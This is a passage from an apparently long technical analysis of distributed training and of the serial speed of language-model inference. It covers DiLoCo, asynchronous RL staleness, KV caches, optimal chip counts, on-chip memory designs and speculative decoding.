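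Covenant-72B scored slightly lower than both data-centre models on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, which measures how well a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differ in data and training recipes as well as in method. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and better data may have made up for some of the quality Covenant-72B lost through rare exchanges. The comparison shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model of this size, but it can't show how much the method lowers quality.

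*Agora* reports a more direct comparison. Its system also lets contributors share the layers of one replica. In a 40-day public run, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The loss stayed close to that of a reference run in one place.

These runs are small by current standards. Covenant-72B used about a two-thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP attributed to the largest runs. It also had few replicas. Each processed about 390,000 tokens per local step, and the run lasted at least 110,000 steps, so at most about 25 replicas, on average, contributed to its 1.1 trillion training tokens.

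### Replicas that don't wait for each other

DiLoCo still makes every replica wait for the slowest one at each exchange. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team removed this wait. Groups of chips train independently and send parts of their weights to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and sends back the result. A group that fails can rejoin later.

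This matters most for very large clusters. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The team simulated such failures while training a model with 5 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue on the remaining chips, compared with 88% for training with eight independent groups. The average score on text tests was 69.8 with eight groups and failures, and 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. The method also matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights, but the team did not test it on a million real chips.

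In a test on chips of different speeds, waiting briefly for slower groups improved the model. When the central program merged each group's weights as soon as they arrived, the average text score was 51.4. Waiting for all eight groups raised the score to 54.4, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. A short grace period gave 55.3 without idling any chips, because the groups were still computing during the wait.

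### Reinforcement learning with many copies

In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and a separate group of chips uses the scores to update one set of weights. The copies then load the new weights.

In the simplest arrangement, the trainer waits for every attempt in a round to finish, and the copies then wait for the trainer. Suppose that 999 copies each write 5,000 tokens and one writes 100,000, all at 50 tokens a second. The short attempts take 100 seconds and the long one takes 2,000, so 999 copies are idle for 95% of the round. Such lengths are realistic for models that reason at length before answering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer for hard problems.

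Developers could stop the long attempts early, but they would lose valuable training data. *DORA* (2026) argues that the longest attempts carry the most information because they contain the intricate reasoning the model is supposed to learn.

If each copy makes one such attempt per round, and each round has to learn from the previous one, 1,000 rounds take at least 2 million seconds, or 23 days. Ten times as many copies would give the trainer more attempts to learn from in each round, but the rounds would still take 23 days. Copies that write twice as fast would finish in under 12 days.

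### Learning from stale attempts

Asynchronous systems let the copies keep writing while the trainer updates the weights. If the trainer makes an update every 100 seconds rather than waiting 2,000 seconds for an attempt to finish, 1,000 updates take about 28 hours instead of 23 days. But the trainer then makes 20 updates during each attempt, so the finished attempt is stale, meaning it shows what an older version of the model would do.

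Staleness matters because the standard update rule assumes that the current model wrote the attempts. A trainer can correct for this by weighting each token by the probability the current model gives it, divided by the probability the older version gave it. If these are 20% and 10%, the token gets a weight of 2. Over a long attempt, the token weights multiply, so small differences add up. If the ratio is 1.01 for each of 1,000 tokens, the whole attempt gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few such attempts can dominate the update. Practical methods therefore limit the weights, which keeps training stable but makes the correction inexact.

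Another approach, described in *PipelineRL* (2025) and *INTELLECT-3* (2025), is to change the weights in the middle of an attempt. The copies pause briefly, load the latest weights and continue the same text. The last tokens of a long attempt then come from a recent version of the model, though the first ones came from an older one.

Swapping weights also makes a model's stored intermediate results out of date. The model keeps these results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. Recomputing them takes longer as the text grows, but keeping them means that the new weights use results computed with the old ones.

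Developers also limit how stale an attempt can get. INTELLECT-3's training system discards an attempt if too many versions of the model helped write it, and ROLL Flash, described in *Part II* (2025), sets a freshness limit for each attempt. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that ranking attempts by age alone may remove harder problems more often, because they take longer to solve.

The speed gains are useful but limited. *Relax* (2026) credits AReaL, an asynchronous system by Wei Fu and colleagues, with speeding up training by a factor of up to 2.77. On mathematical problems, PACE, the filtering method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, reached its best performance in 2 hours and 54 minutes, sooner than both the synchronous and the asynchronous methods compared with it.

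These gains come mainly from keeping chips busy, so they end once idle chips no longer slow training. *PipelineRL* acknowledges that with plentiful hardware, learning speed depends on how fast a copy can generate text and how long the environment takes to respond. In the example above, asynchronous training fits 1,000 updates into 28 hours, but one copy can complete only 50 long attempts in a row in that time. If a model must make 1,000 attempts of 33 minutes each, learning from each one before starting the next, it still needs 23 days.

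### Can copies pool what they learn?

In a 2023 forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like*, Jacob Steinhardt argues that copies of a model have a large advantage over people because they can share what they learn. Each copy would compute a weight update from its own experience, and a central server would average the updates and apply them to every copy. He credits the argument to Geoffrey Hinton. Steinhardt estimates that in 2030 an organisation could have about a million copies learning at human speed, for a total of 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning per day.

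Pooling what many copies learn does work, because data parallelism, DiLoCo and reinforcement learning with many copies all depend on it. Steinhardt recognises that pooling is efficient only below the critical batch size, and his numbers pass a rough check. At his figures of 380 words a minute and 1.33 tokens per word, a million copies process about 8.4 million tokens a second. The largest critical batch size measured for the OLMo models is 17 million tokens, which the copies would process in two seconds. The server could then make about 43,000 useful updates a day, if it could keep up and if the copies' experience were as informative as ordinary training text.

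The comparison with human years is weaker. A person who learns for 2,500 years has about 900,000 days in a row and can use each day's lessons to decide what to try on the next. A million copies working for one day have a million days of experience, but all at the same time. They could learn a million separate facts or skills, but if a task takes a day, none of them can begin it with the results of another copy's attempt.

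In the 2023 DiLoCo experiment, taking eight times as many successive steps lowered perplexity by 1.51, while using eight replicas that pooled their updates lowered it by 1.21. The replicas therefore achieved about 80% of the improvement in an eighth of the time. Using 64 replicas took eight times as much computation as using eight, but raised the share only to 84%. The model was small and the task was predicting text, so these percentages may not carry over to other kinds of learning.

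Pooling also requires models that learn well from their work. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), expects sharing knowledge across copies to become a key advantage of future systems. But he observes that AI companies were still training their models in particular workplace skills in advance, and he takes this as a sign that they expected the models to remain poor at learning on the job.

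## How fast one copy can produce text

Extra copies don't shorten the wait for one long answer, such as a 100,000-token attempt in reinforcement learning. That wait depends on the serial speed of the copy producing the answer. A copy running alone spends most of its time moving weights out of memory and exchanging partial results between chips, and little of it on arithmetic.

### Reading the weights for every token

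For every new token, a GPU has to stream the weights that the model uses in from main memory again. For a single chip that serves one or more copies, Erdil gives

time per token = the larger of (weights × bytes per weight / memory bandwidth) and (2 × weights × copies / arithmetic speed).

Only the larger term counts because the chip can calculate while it reads.

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It holds only 80 gigabytes, but if it had room for the whole model, reading the weights for each token would take 42 milliseconds and the arithmetic would take 0.14 milliseconds. The copy would write 24 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

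Copies can share each weight a chip reads, so companies collect requests from many users and run them through the model together, which engineers call batching.

| Copies in the batch | Reading weights | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 0.14 ms | 24 | 24 |
| 30 | 42 ms | 4.2 ms | 24 | 720 |
| 300 | 42 ms | 42 ms | 24 | 7,100 |
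| 3,000 | 42 ms | 420 ms | 2.4 | 7,100 |

The first 300 copies are almost free. Beyond that, each copy slows down and the total stays the same. The turning point is

copies = bytes per weight × arithmetic speed / (2 × memory bandwidth),

which is about 300 for an H100 whatever the size of the model.

Copies of a mixture-of-experts model share fewer weight reads at first. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer for each token, so a copy running alone reads about 3% of the expert weights. A second copy will mostly need different experts. If the choices are random and independent, b copies together need a fraction 1 − (1 − 8/256)^b of the experts, which is 64% for 32 copies and 96% for 100. Each added copy therefore slows the others until nearly all the experts are in use. After that, further copies share the reads as in an ordinary model.

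### The KV cache

Copies can't share everything the chip reads. For attention, each layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the key to determine how much information they receive from the value. Keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in main memory, in the KV cache. Each copy needs its own cache because it has its own text, and the chip has to read that entire cache each time it writes a token for that copy.

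Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. For each token, every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, so a token adds 126 × 16 × 128, or about 258,000 numbers. At one byte per number, the keys and values for a text of 64,000 tokens take up 16.5 gigabytes. That is small next to the 405 gigabytes of weights, but 32 copies with texts of this length need 528 gigabytes for their keys and values.

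The cache was far larger in older designs. Attention consists of many parallel comparisons, called heads, and each head used to have its own keys and values. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, calculate that such a model with more than 500 billion weights would need 3 terabytes of cache, three times the size of its weights, for 512 copies with only 2,048 tokens each. In Google's PaLM, which they studied, all heads share one set of keys and values, which allowed texts up to 32 times as long.

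Most later models use a compromise in which small groups of heads share cached data. Each number from the cache is then used in two operations per head in the group. At two bytes per number, a group of 12 heads does 12 operations per byte, while an H100 needs about 300 per byte to be fully used. Utilisation during this part of the work therefore can't exceed about 4%, and a larger batch doesn't raise it, because each added copy has its own cache. Erdil estimates that groups of around 100 heads would be needed to remove the bottleneck.

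His example is Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens, each copy has 36 gigabytes of cache. With more than seven copies, the chips spend more time reading caches than reading weights. At $2 per GPU-hour, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens written. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, but it does several times as much arithmetic in attention.

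### Splitting matrices into smaller blocks

One chip would limit the 70-billion-weight model to 24 tokens a second. Several chips can read different parts of the weights at the same time, so the model's speed also depends on how far engineers can divide the work.

*How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) cuts each weight matrix into square blocks and gives each GPU one block. In the paper's example, multiplying a matrix 4,096 numbers wide by a batch of 256 tokens takes about 25 microseconds on one A100. Four A100s, each with a block 2,048 wide, take about 6 microseconds.

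In general, suppose that a block is m numbers wide and the batch has b tokens, one from each copy. At two bytes per number, a GPU does 2m²b operations. It moves 2m² bytes of weights and 4mb bytes of inputs and outputs through its memory, and exchanges 4mb bytes with other machines. The time for one multiplication is the largest of three terms:

2m²b / C, (2m² + 4mb) / M and 4mb / B,

where C is the arithmetic speed, M the memory bandwidth and B the network bandwidth.

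With a fast enough network, the smallest piece of work that keeps the arithmetic units fully busy has a block width m and a batch size b both equal to 3C/M. On an A100, which can do C = 312 trillion operations a second and read M = 2 terabytes a second from memory, this is a block 468 numbers wide and a batch of 468 copies. The piece takes 54C²/M³, or 0.66 microseconds. This time doesn't depend on the width of the whole matrix, because a wider matrix is split into more blocks on more GPUs.

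Dividing both m and b by k cuts the arithmetic per GPU by a factor of k³ but the memory traffic by only k², so memory becomes the bottleneck. The multiplication takes 1/k² as long and utilisation drops to 1/k. Halving utilisation therefore makes the model four times as fast, but it requires four times as many GPUs, which together serve half as many copies (see "Many copies or fast copies from a fixed pool of chips").

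For an actual cluster of A100s, Steinhardt assumes a slower network, 30 to 50% utilisation and about 1.5 microseconds of latency. Each multiplication then takes perhaps 4 to 5 microseconds. By his count, DeepMind's Chinchilla needs 160 in a row, two for each of its 80 layers, so a forward pass takes about 0.7 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,400 tokens a second. He notes that a person takes around 250 milliseconds to read one word.

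He says the result is what is possible in principle. His k² rule leaves out latency, though he acknowledges that latency eventually becomes the bottleneck. The table adds his 1.5 microseconds to the ideal time for one multiplication.

| Factor k | Ideal utilisation | Ideal time | Time with latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.66 µs | 2.16 µs |
| 2 | 50% | 0.16 µs | 1.66 µs |
| 4 | 25% | 0.04 µs | 1.54 µs |
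| 10 | 10% | 0.007 µs | 1.51 µs |

Without latency, k = 10 would make the model 100 times as fast. With latency, the gain is about 40%.

### Why there is a best number of chips

Latency also grows as more chips take part. Erdil includes this in his formula for the time per token. He assumes that N chips divide each matrix along both dimensions, like a grid, so that each all-reduce involves about √N of them. A ring of √N chips needs 2(√N − 1) hops to add up its partial results. If the batch isn't too large, this gives

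time per token = layers × all-reduces per layer × 2(√N − 1) × delay per hop + weights × bytes per weight / (N × memory bandwidth).

The first term grows with the number of chips and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

N = (weights × bytes per weight / (memory bandwidth × layers × all-reduces per layer × delay per hop))^(2/3).

Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and four all-reduces per layer, or 320 in total. At 1 microsecond per hop, these come to 0.32 milliseconds. One chip would need 41.8 milliseconds to read the weights, so the best number of chips is (41.8/0.32)^(2/3), or about 26.

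| Chips | Communication delay | Reading weights | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 41.8 ms | 41.8 ms | 24 |
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.4 ms | 11.1 ms | 90 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 6.4 ms | 156 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.5 ms | 221 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.2 ms | 236 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 5.1 ms | 195 |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |

With 256 chips, the model is less than half as fast as with 26. A tree would reduce but not eliminate the delay for groups this large, so the last row underestimates the speed. Speed changes fairly little near the optimum, and 16 chips achieve 94% of the best speed.

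More network bandwidth would hardly speed up text generation. The list of numbers for one token in this model takes up about 16 kilobytes and crosses an NVLink connection in a small fraction of a microsecond, so for small batches nearly all the communication time is latency.

The four all-reduces follow the four successive multiplications in a standard layer, two in attention and two in the part that widens and narrows the list. PaLM runs these two parts in parallel, which can reduce the count to two. With two all-reduces per layer, the 70-billion-weight model would run fastest on 41 chips, at about 360 tokens a second.

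Real software is slower than 1 microsecond per hop suggests. Erdil's more detailed model adds a fixed 6.8 microseconds to start each all-reduce, about 10 more each time the number of servers taking part doubles, and 4 microseconds to start each calculation. It also assumes that an H100 sustains only 75% of its memory bandwidth. For the same language model at one byte per weight, it gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second on 24 H100s, where the simple formula gives about 310. An alternative communication protocol in Nvidia's library has a base latency of 30 microseconds on an eight-GPU server, even for a single byte, according to Erdil. At that delay, 320 all-reduces take 9.6 milliseconds, which limits the language model to about 100 tokens a second.

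In 2024, the fastest service on Nvidia chips generated about 150 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B and 400 with Llama 3 8B. The simple formula gives maximums of 234 and 966, respectively, which is reasonably close for a formula with no fitted constants, but the agreement is partly luck. Erdil's detailed model can't reproduce the leading service's combination of speed and price for the 70B model without speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check together (see "Hardware and decoding methods that make one copy faster").

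### What faster synchronisation would allow

Chip designers could reduce the delay between chips. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia, ask how fast models could run if they did. Their model, LIMINAL, estimates

time per token = the larger of (arithmetic time) and (memory time) + synchronisation delay.

It assumes three synchronisations per layer, each lasting 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part and 0.2 microseconds when fewer do. These delays are based on other kinds of fast interconnect, not on measurements of GPU clusters. The reference chip, based on Nvidia's Blackwell, reads 4 terabytes a second, and each weight takes up one byte.

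With Llama 3.1 405B on 128 of these chips, one copy needs

- 405 gigabytes / (128 × 4 terabytes a second) = 0.79 milliseconds for reading weights, and
- 126 layers × 3 × 1.5 microseconds = 0.57 milliseconds for synchronisation.

The total is 1.36 milliseconds, or about 740 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues report 776 tokens a second for a text of 4,000 tokens. The difference disappears if the bandwidth is given in terabytes of 2⁴⁰ bytes. With a text of 128,000 tokens, the speed falls only to 743, because one copy's KV cache is small compared with the weights.

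In LIMINAL, unlike in Erdil's analysis, the delay doesn't grow beyond 16 chips, so speed doesn't peak at a particular number of chips. The same language model produces 86 tokens a second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. Davies and colleagues stop at 128 because they expect delays to be excessive in larger groups.

They also vary the synchronisation delay from 0.2 to 10 microseconds. Even at 10 microseconds, the 128 chips would produce about 220 tokens a second, well above the rate for 8 chips with a delay of 0.2 microseconds. With memory of this speed, the extra bandwidth from more chips outweighs a long delay.

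### Faster kinds of memory

If memory were infinitely fast, the 128 chips would still spend 0.57 milliseconds per token on synchronisation, and the model could not exceed about 1,760 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues consider several faster memories that could come close to this limit: HBM4, the next generation of the memory now on GPUs; stacked DRAM, which places layers of memory on top of one another; and SRAM, the small, fast memory on the processor die. The speeds in the table are calculated with the LIMINAL formula for Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 chips, leaving out the KV cache.

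| Memory | Bandwidth per chip | Capacity per chip | Tokens per second, 1.5 µs delay | Tokens per second, 0.2 µs delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e (reference) | 4 TB/s | 96 GB | 740 | 1,150 |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 192 GB | 1,350 | 4,000 |
| Stacked DRAM | 30 TB/s | 36 GB | 1,490 | 5,500 |
| SRAM | 117 TB/s | 0.5 GB | 1,680 | 9,700 |
| Infinitely fast | no limit | no limit | 1,760 | 13,200 |

SRAM has 29 times the bandwidth of the reference chip, but with a synchronisation delay of 1.5 microseconds it makes the model only 2.3 times as fast. With a delay of 0.2 microseconds, it makes the model more than eight times as fast. Faster memory therefore speeds up the model much more when the synchronisation delay is also shorter.

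SRAM also holds very little data. The weights alone would fill about 800 chips, in seven groups that each hold some of the layers. Because the groups work in turn, the last five or six add capacity but no speed. Davies and colleagues also model a wafer-sized chip that has 11 gigabytes of memory and synchronises in 0.8 microseconds. They find that both this chip and the SRAM design can be nearly ten times less cost-effective than designs with DRAM when users don't need high speed.

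For the three models they study, they expect the faster memories to allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second with texts of 128,000 tokens. They conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens a second would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms. At that speed, Llama 3.1 405B would have 0.8 microseconds for each layer, including the layer's three synchronisations.

LIMINAL leaves out software overhead and assumes that weights always arrive in time. It compares its formula's prediction for one multiplication from Llama 3.1 405B with a measurement on an H100. The formula gave 146 microseconds, but the GPU took 736, partly because of the delay in starting each calculation and partly because the software did not fetch data early enough. LIMINAL also compares its predictions for whole models with a detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip.

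| Model | LIMINAL, tokens per second | Detailed simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,053 | 463 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 495 | 283 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 537 | 342 |

If the estimate of 776 is too high by the same factor as the estimate here for Llama 3.1 405B, the real speed would be about 440.

### Why depth slows a model more than width

Engineers can divide a wide layer among many chips, but they can't run a layer before the one below it has finished. Quadrupling the number of layers in the 70-billion-weight model quadruples its weights and every term in Erdil's formula, so the best time rises from 4.2 to 16.9 milliseconds. Doubling the width also quadruples the weights, but the best time rises only to 7.1 milliseconds, on 65 chips instead of 26. The whole increase comes from the extra time needed to synchronise more chips. In Steinhardt's calculation, where the delay is fixed, width has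 no effect on speed.

In practice, developers increase both. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in the Chinchilla models, Erdil's formula implies that the time per token grows as the square root of the number of weights. Pope and colleagues' best times for PaLM were 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion weights, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. These fit the square-root rule well. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, it predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger models.

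Mixture-of-experts models separate size from depth more clearly. *Serving Intelligence*, a talk by Sankaralingam, one of LIMINAL's developers, gives estimates for newer models on 128 chips. The layer counts in the table come from the published models.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Layers | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 116 billion | 5 billion | 36 | 5,000 |
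| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 43 billion | 61 | 2,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 694 billion | 61 billion | 61 | 2,400 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68 billion | 68 billion | 80 | 2,100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 234 billion | 21 billion | 94 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 402 billion | 402 billion | 126 | 780 |

The models with fewer layers are faster throughout. Kimi K2 has four times as many weights as Qwen3-235B and uses twice as many per token, but it is faster because it has a third fewer layers. Its larger size adds little time because 128 chips read 43 gigabytes in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

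The 2025 study's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was 661 tokens a second, because its formula included the time to read all of the model's weights for every token. Reading only the 61 billion weights in use takes about 0.12 milliseconds instead of 1.3, which is enough to explain most of the increase to the current estimate of 2,400.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates and measurements of serial speed range from a few dozen to more than a thousand tokens a second. An earlier post by Erdil, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, gives one of the lowest estimates, 50 tokens a second. It assumes 200 multiplications in a row at 100 microseconds each, or 20 milliseconds per token. Pope and colleagues measured 29 milliseconds per token, or 34 tokens a second, for PaLM with 540 billion weights. Dividing each time by the number of layers removes the effect of depth.

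| Source | Model and chips | Time per token | Tokens per second | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* | 100 layers, A100s | 20 ms | 50 | 200 µs |
| Pope and colleagues, measured | PaLM 540B, 64 TPU v4s | 29 ms | 34 | 250 µs |
| Erdil, simple formula | 70 billion weights, 26 H100s | 4.2 ms | 236 | 53 µs |
| Davies and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B, 128 future-style chips | 1.3 ms | 776 | 10 µs |
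| Steinhardt | Chinchilla, A100s | 0.7 ms | 1,400 | 9 µs |

The estimate of 50 tokens a second assumes high utilisation, so it is a limit for cheap serving rather than for the fastest possible copy. On an A100, a multiplication has to last about 100 microseconds to come close to the chip's peak speed, which also requires a large batch. At the A100's minimum of about 4.5 microseconds per multiplication (see "How large a training run communication allows"), the 200 multiplications for each token take 0.9 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 1,100 tokens a second, ignoring communication between chips.

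Steinhardt's 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication is close to this minimum. It leaves almost no time for the arithmetic or for adding up results across chips, so 0.7 milliseconds is probably too optimistic for A100s.

Pope and colleagues tried to make PaLM fast, using a small batch and one byte per weight, so their result is slow for different reasons. A TPU v4 reads about 1.2 terabytes a second, roughly a third as much as an H100, and 64 of them need about 7 milliseconds to read PaLM's 540 gigabytes of weights. The other 22 milliseconds per token went to communication, arithmetic and overhead across 118 layers. Erdil's simple formula gives PaLM a maximum of 86 tokens a second on 79 H100s, about two and a half times the measured speed.

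The gap between Erdil's and LIMINAL's speed estimates comes almost entirely from the delay between chips. Erdil's formula gives a delay of 8 microseconds per all-reduce on 26 chips and 21 microseconds on 128 chips, while LIMINAL assumes 1.5 microseconds for any number of chips from 17 to 128. If Llama 3.1 405B ran on LIMINAL's chips with Erdil's delays, its top speed would be about 127 tokens a second, on 34 chips, instead of 776. Both calculations use the same model, memory and number of bytes per weight.

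## Hardware and decoding methods that make one copy faster

To generate each token, the chips running a copy must read the model's weights and exchange partial results. Engineers can make the copy faster by speeding up either step or by producing several tokens per forward pass.

### Fewer bits and fewer weights

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit scheme, a group of weights shares one scale, and the software divides each weight by that scale and rounds the result to a whole number from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.05, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.07 are stored as 6, −2 and 1, which the chip uses as 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05.

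At 4 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model from "How fast one copy can produce text" shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 35. A single H100 could read it in 10.4 milliseconds instead of 41.8, so one copy would write 96 tokens a second instead of 24. A group of chips gains less, because the exchanges between chips take as long as before. The top speed under Erdil's simple formula rises from 236 to about 410 tokens a second, and reaching it takes 10 chips instead of 26.

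*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reviews several ways to limit the damage from rounding. GPTQ compensates for rounding errors as it compresses a model. It can compress a model with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in a few GPU-hours, with minimal loss of accuracy. AWQ protects the small share of weights that multiply the largest intermediate results.

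Rounding the intermediate results is harder. In models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few positions in each token's list hold values around 100 times the typical size. An 8-bit scale wide enough to include them has only about 127 steps on each side of zero, so a typical value rounds to about one step and loses nearly all its detail. Software can keep these positions at higher precision or shift part of their size into the weights. A single copy doesn't need to round its intermediate results, because they take up very little memory compared with the weights.

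Chips also save time by reading fewer weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. A copy running alone therefore reads about 3% of the weights per token, although the chips must still store all of them.

Developers can also set some weights to zero and skip them. This works well on ordinary chips only if the zeros follow a regular pattern, such as two zeros in every four weights. At 16 bits per weight, the two remaining weights and their position labels take up 36 bits instead of 64. Scattered zeros could save more in theory, but Patel and Singh note that they make memory access irregular, which general-purpose hardware handles poorly.

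### Keeping the weights on the chip

Some companies replace the main memory with SRAM on the processor die. Groq, a chip company unrelated to xAI's Grok models, builds small chips of this kind. Cerebras builds a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into dozens of chips. The table uses capacities and bandwidths from Patel and Singh. The last two columns are calculated by division, and the final column assumes the 140-gigabyte model.

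| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read the whole memory | Chips needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms | 2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 24 ms | 1 |
| Groq LPU | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 0.003 ms | about 600 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms | 4 |

In practice, Groq needs about 576 chips in nine racks to serve a Llama model of this size. Patel and Singh put the speed at about 300 tokens a second per user, or 3.3 milliseconds per token, which is roughly ten times as fast as an H100. Even if the chips worked one after another, reading all the weights at 80 terabytes a second would take only 1.75 milliseconds, so at least 1.5 milliseconds per token are spent on something other than reading weights.

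On Cerebras's wafers, reading the weights takes an even smaller share of the time per token. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol on them at up to 750 tokens a second, or 1.33 milliseconds per token. Cerebras (2026) explains that the model is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but even if the weights filled 23 wafers, about a trillion bytes, reading them one wafer after another would take only about 0.05 milliseconds.

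Dividing a model by layers like this is called pipeline parallelism, and it is usually a poor choice for fast service on GPUs. Erdil points out that its only real use there is to fit a large model into memory. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so above about 42 tokens a second it can't read a full memory of weights for each token, and memory capacity no longer limits the design. A wafer reads its whole memory in 2 microseconds, so capacity limits it long before bandwidth does.

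This speed leaves room for fewer copies. AI Central's *Cerebras* explains that SRAM takes up far more area per gigabyte than GPU memory and costs more to produce. The WSE-3 has 57 times the area of an H100's processor die but only about half as much memory as the H100 package. That SRAM also has to hold each copy's KV cache.

At one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B would fit on ten wafers with only 35 gigabytes to spare, enough for the caches of two copies, each with a text of 64,000 tokens. Eight B200s would have room for 68 such copies. Cerebras also sells external memory with far more capacity, but fetching data from outside the wafer for every token would lose the wafers' speed advantage.

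Designers can go further and build a finished model's weights into the circuits, so that the chip never has to load them. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas announced such a chip for Llama 3.1 8B and claimed about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. The chip stores some weights in 3 bits and others in 6, and the company acknowledged some loss of quality. A chip like this can't switch to a better model, and a model 50 times as large would need many such chips.

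Despite these drawbacks, large buyers have invested heavily in on-chip memory. Patel and Singh report that Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, reportedly for about $20 billion. A month later OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028 for more than $10 billion.

### Faster synchronisation

Once reading is fast, the exchanges between chips take up most of the remaining time. In Erdil's detailed model, spreading an all-reduce over two servers instead of one adds about 10 microseconds. If all 320 exchanges in the 70-billion-weight model spanned two servers, each token would take about 3.2 milliseconds longer. A group of 26 GPUs fits inside one of Nvidia's GB200 racks, so it doesn't have to use the slower network. Nvidia reports that such a rack generates about thirty times as many tokens as an equivalent group from the previous generation, but that figure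 measures throughput, not serial speed.

Wafer-scale chips instead shorten the distance data travel. The cores that share a layer exchange data across the silicon, and data leave the wafer only at the boundary between two groups of layers. Groq reduces delays with a compiler that schedules each operation in advance, so the chips don't have to order competing transfers at run time.

A change to the model can remove some exchanges altogether. In a standard layer, the feed-forward block, which widens and narrows the list of numbers, starts only after attention has finished:

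x′ = x + attention(x), then output = x′ + feedforward(x′).

If both blocks use the same input, chips can compute them side by side:

output = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x).

PaLM halves the number of all-reduces by having each chip add its partial results from the two blocks before sending them. In Google's tests, the change slightly lowered the quality of a model with 8 billion weights but not of one with 62 billion.

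Developers can also use fewer, wider layers. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests fusing several layers of a trained model into one wide layer. The table applies Erdil's simple formula to each change, with the same delay of 1 microsecond per hop.

| Change to the 70-billion-weight model | Best number of chips | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 236 |
| 4-bit weights | 10 | 410 |
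| Two all-reduces per layer instead of four | 41 | 360 |
| 40 layers instead of 80, same total weights | 41 | 360 |
| All three | 26 | 945 |

The combination is four times as fast because it cuts both the reading and the communication to a quarter. The formula covers only speed, but a model with half as many layers also does half as many computations in sequence for each token, which can limit the problems it can solve (see "Which problems need serial steps").

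### Speculative decoding

A large model normally generates one token per pass, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass by processing them in parallel, as it does with a prompt. Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to propose these tokens. Teams at Google and DeepMind published the method independently in 2022 and 2023.

1. The small draft model writes n tokens, one after another. The software records the probability q that the draft model gave to each possible token at each position.
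2. The large model processes all n drafted tokens in one forward pass, which gives its own probabilities p for the same positions and for the position after them.
3. Starting with the first drafted token, the software accepts each token x with probability p(x)/q(x), or with certainty if p(x) is larger than q(x).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to p − q, counting only tokens for which p is larger than q.
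5. If it accepts all n tokens, it draws one more from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

This procedure produces each token exactly as often as the large model would on its own. Suppose there are only three possible next words.

| Word | Draft model (q) | Large model (p) | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
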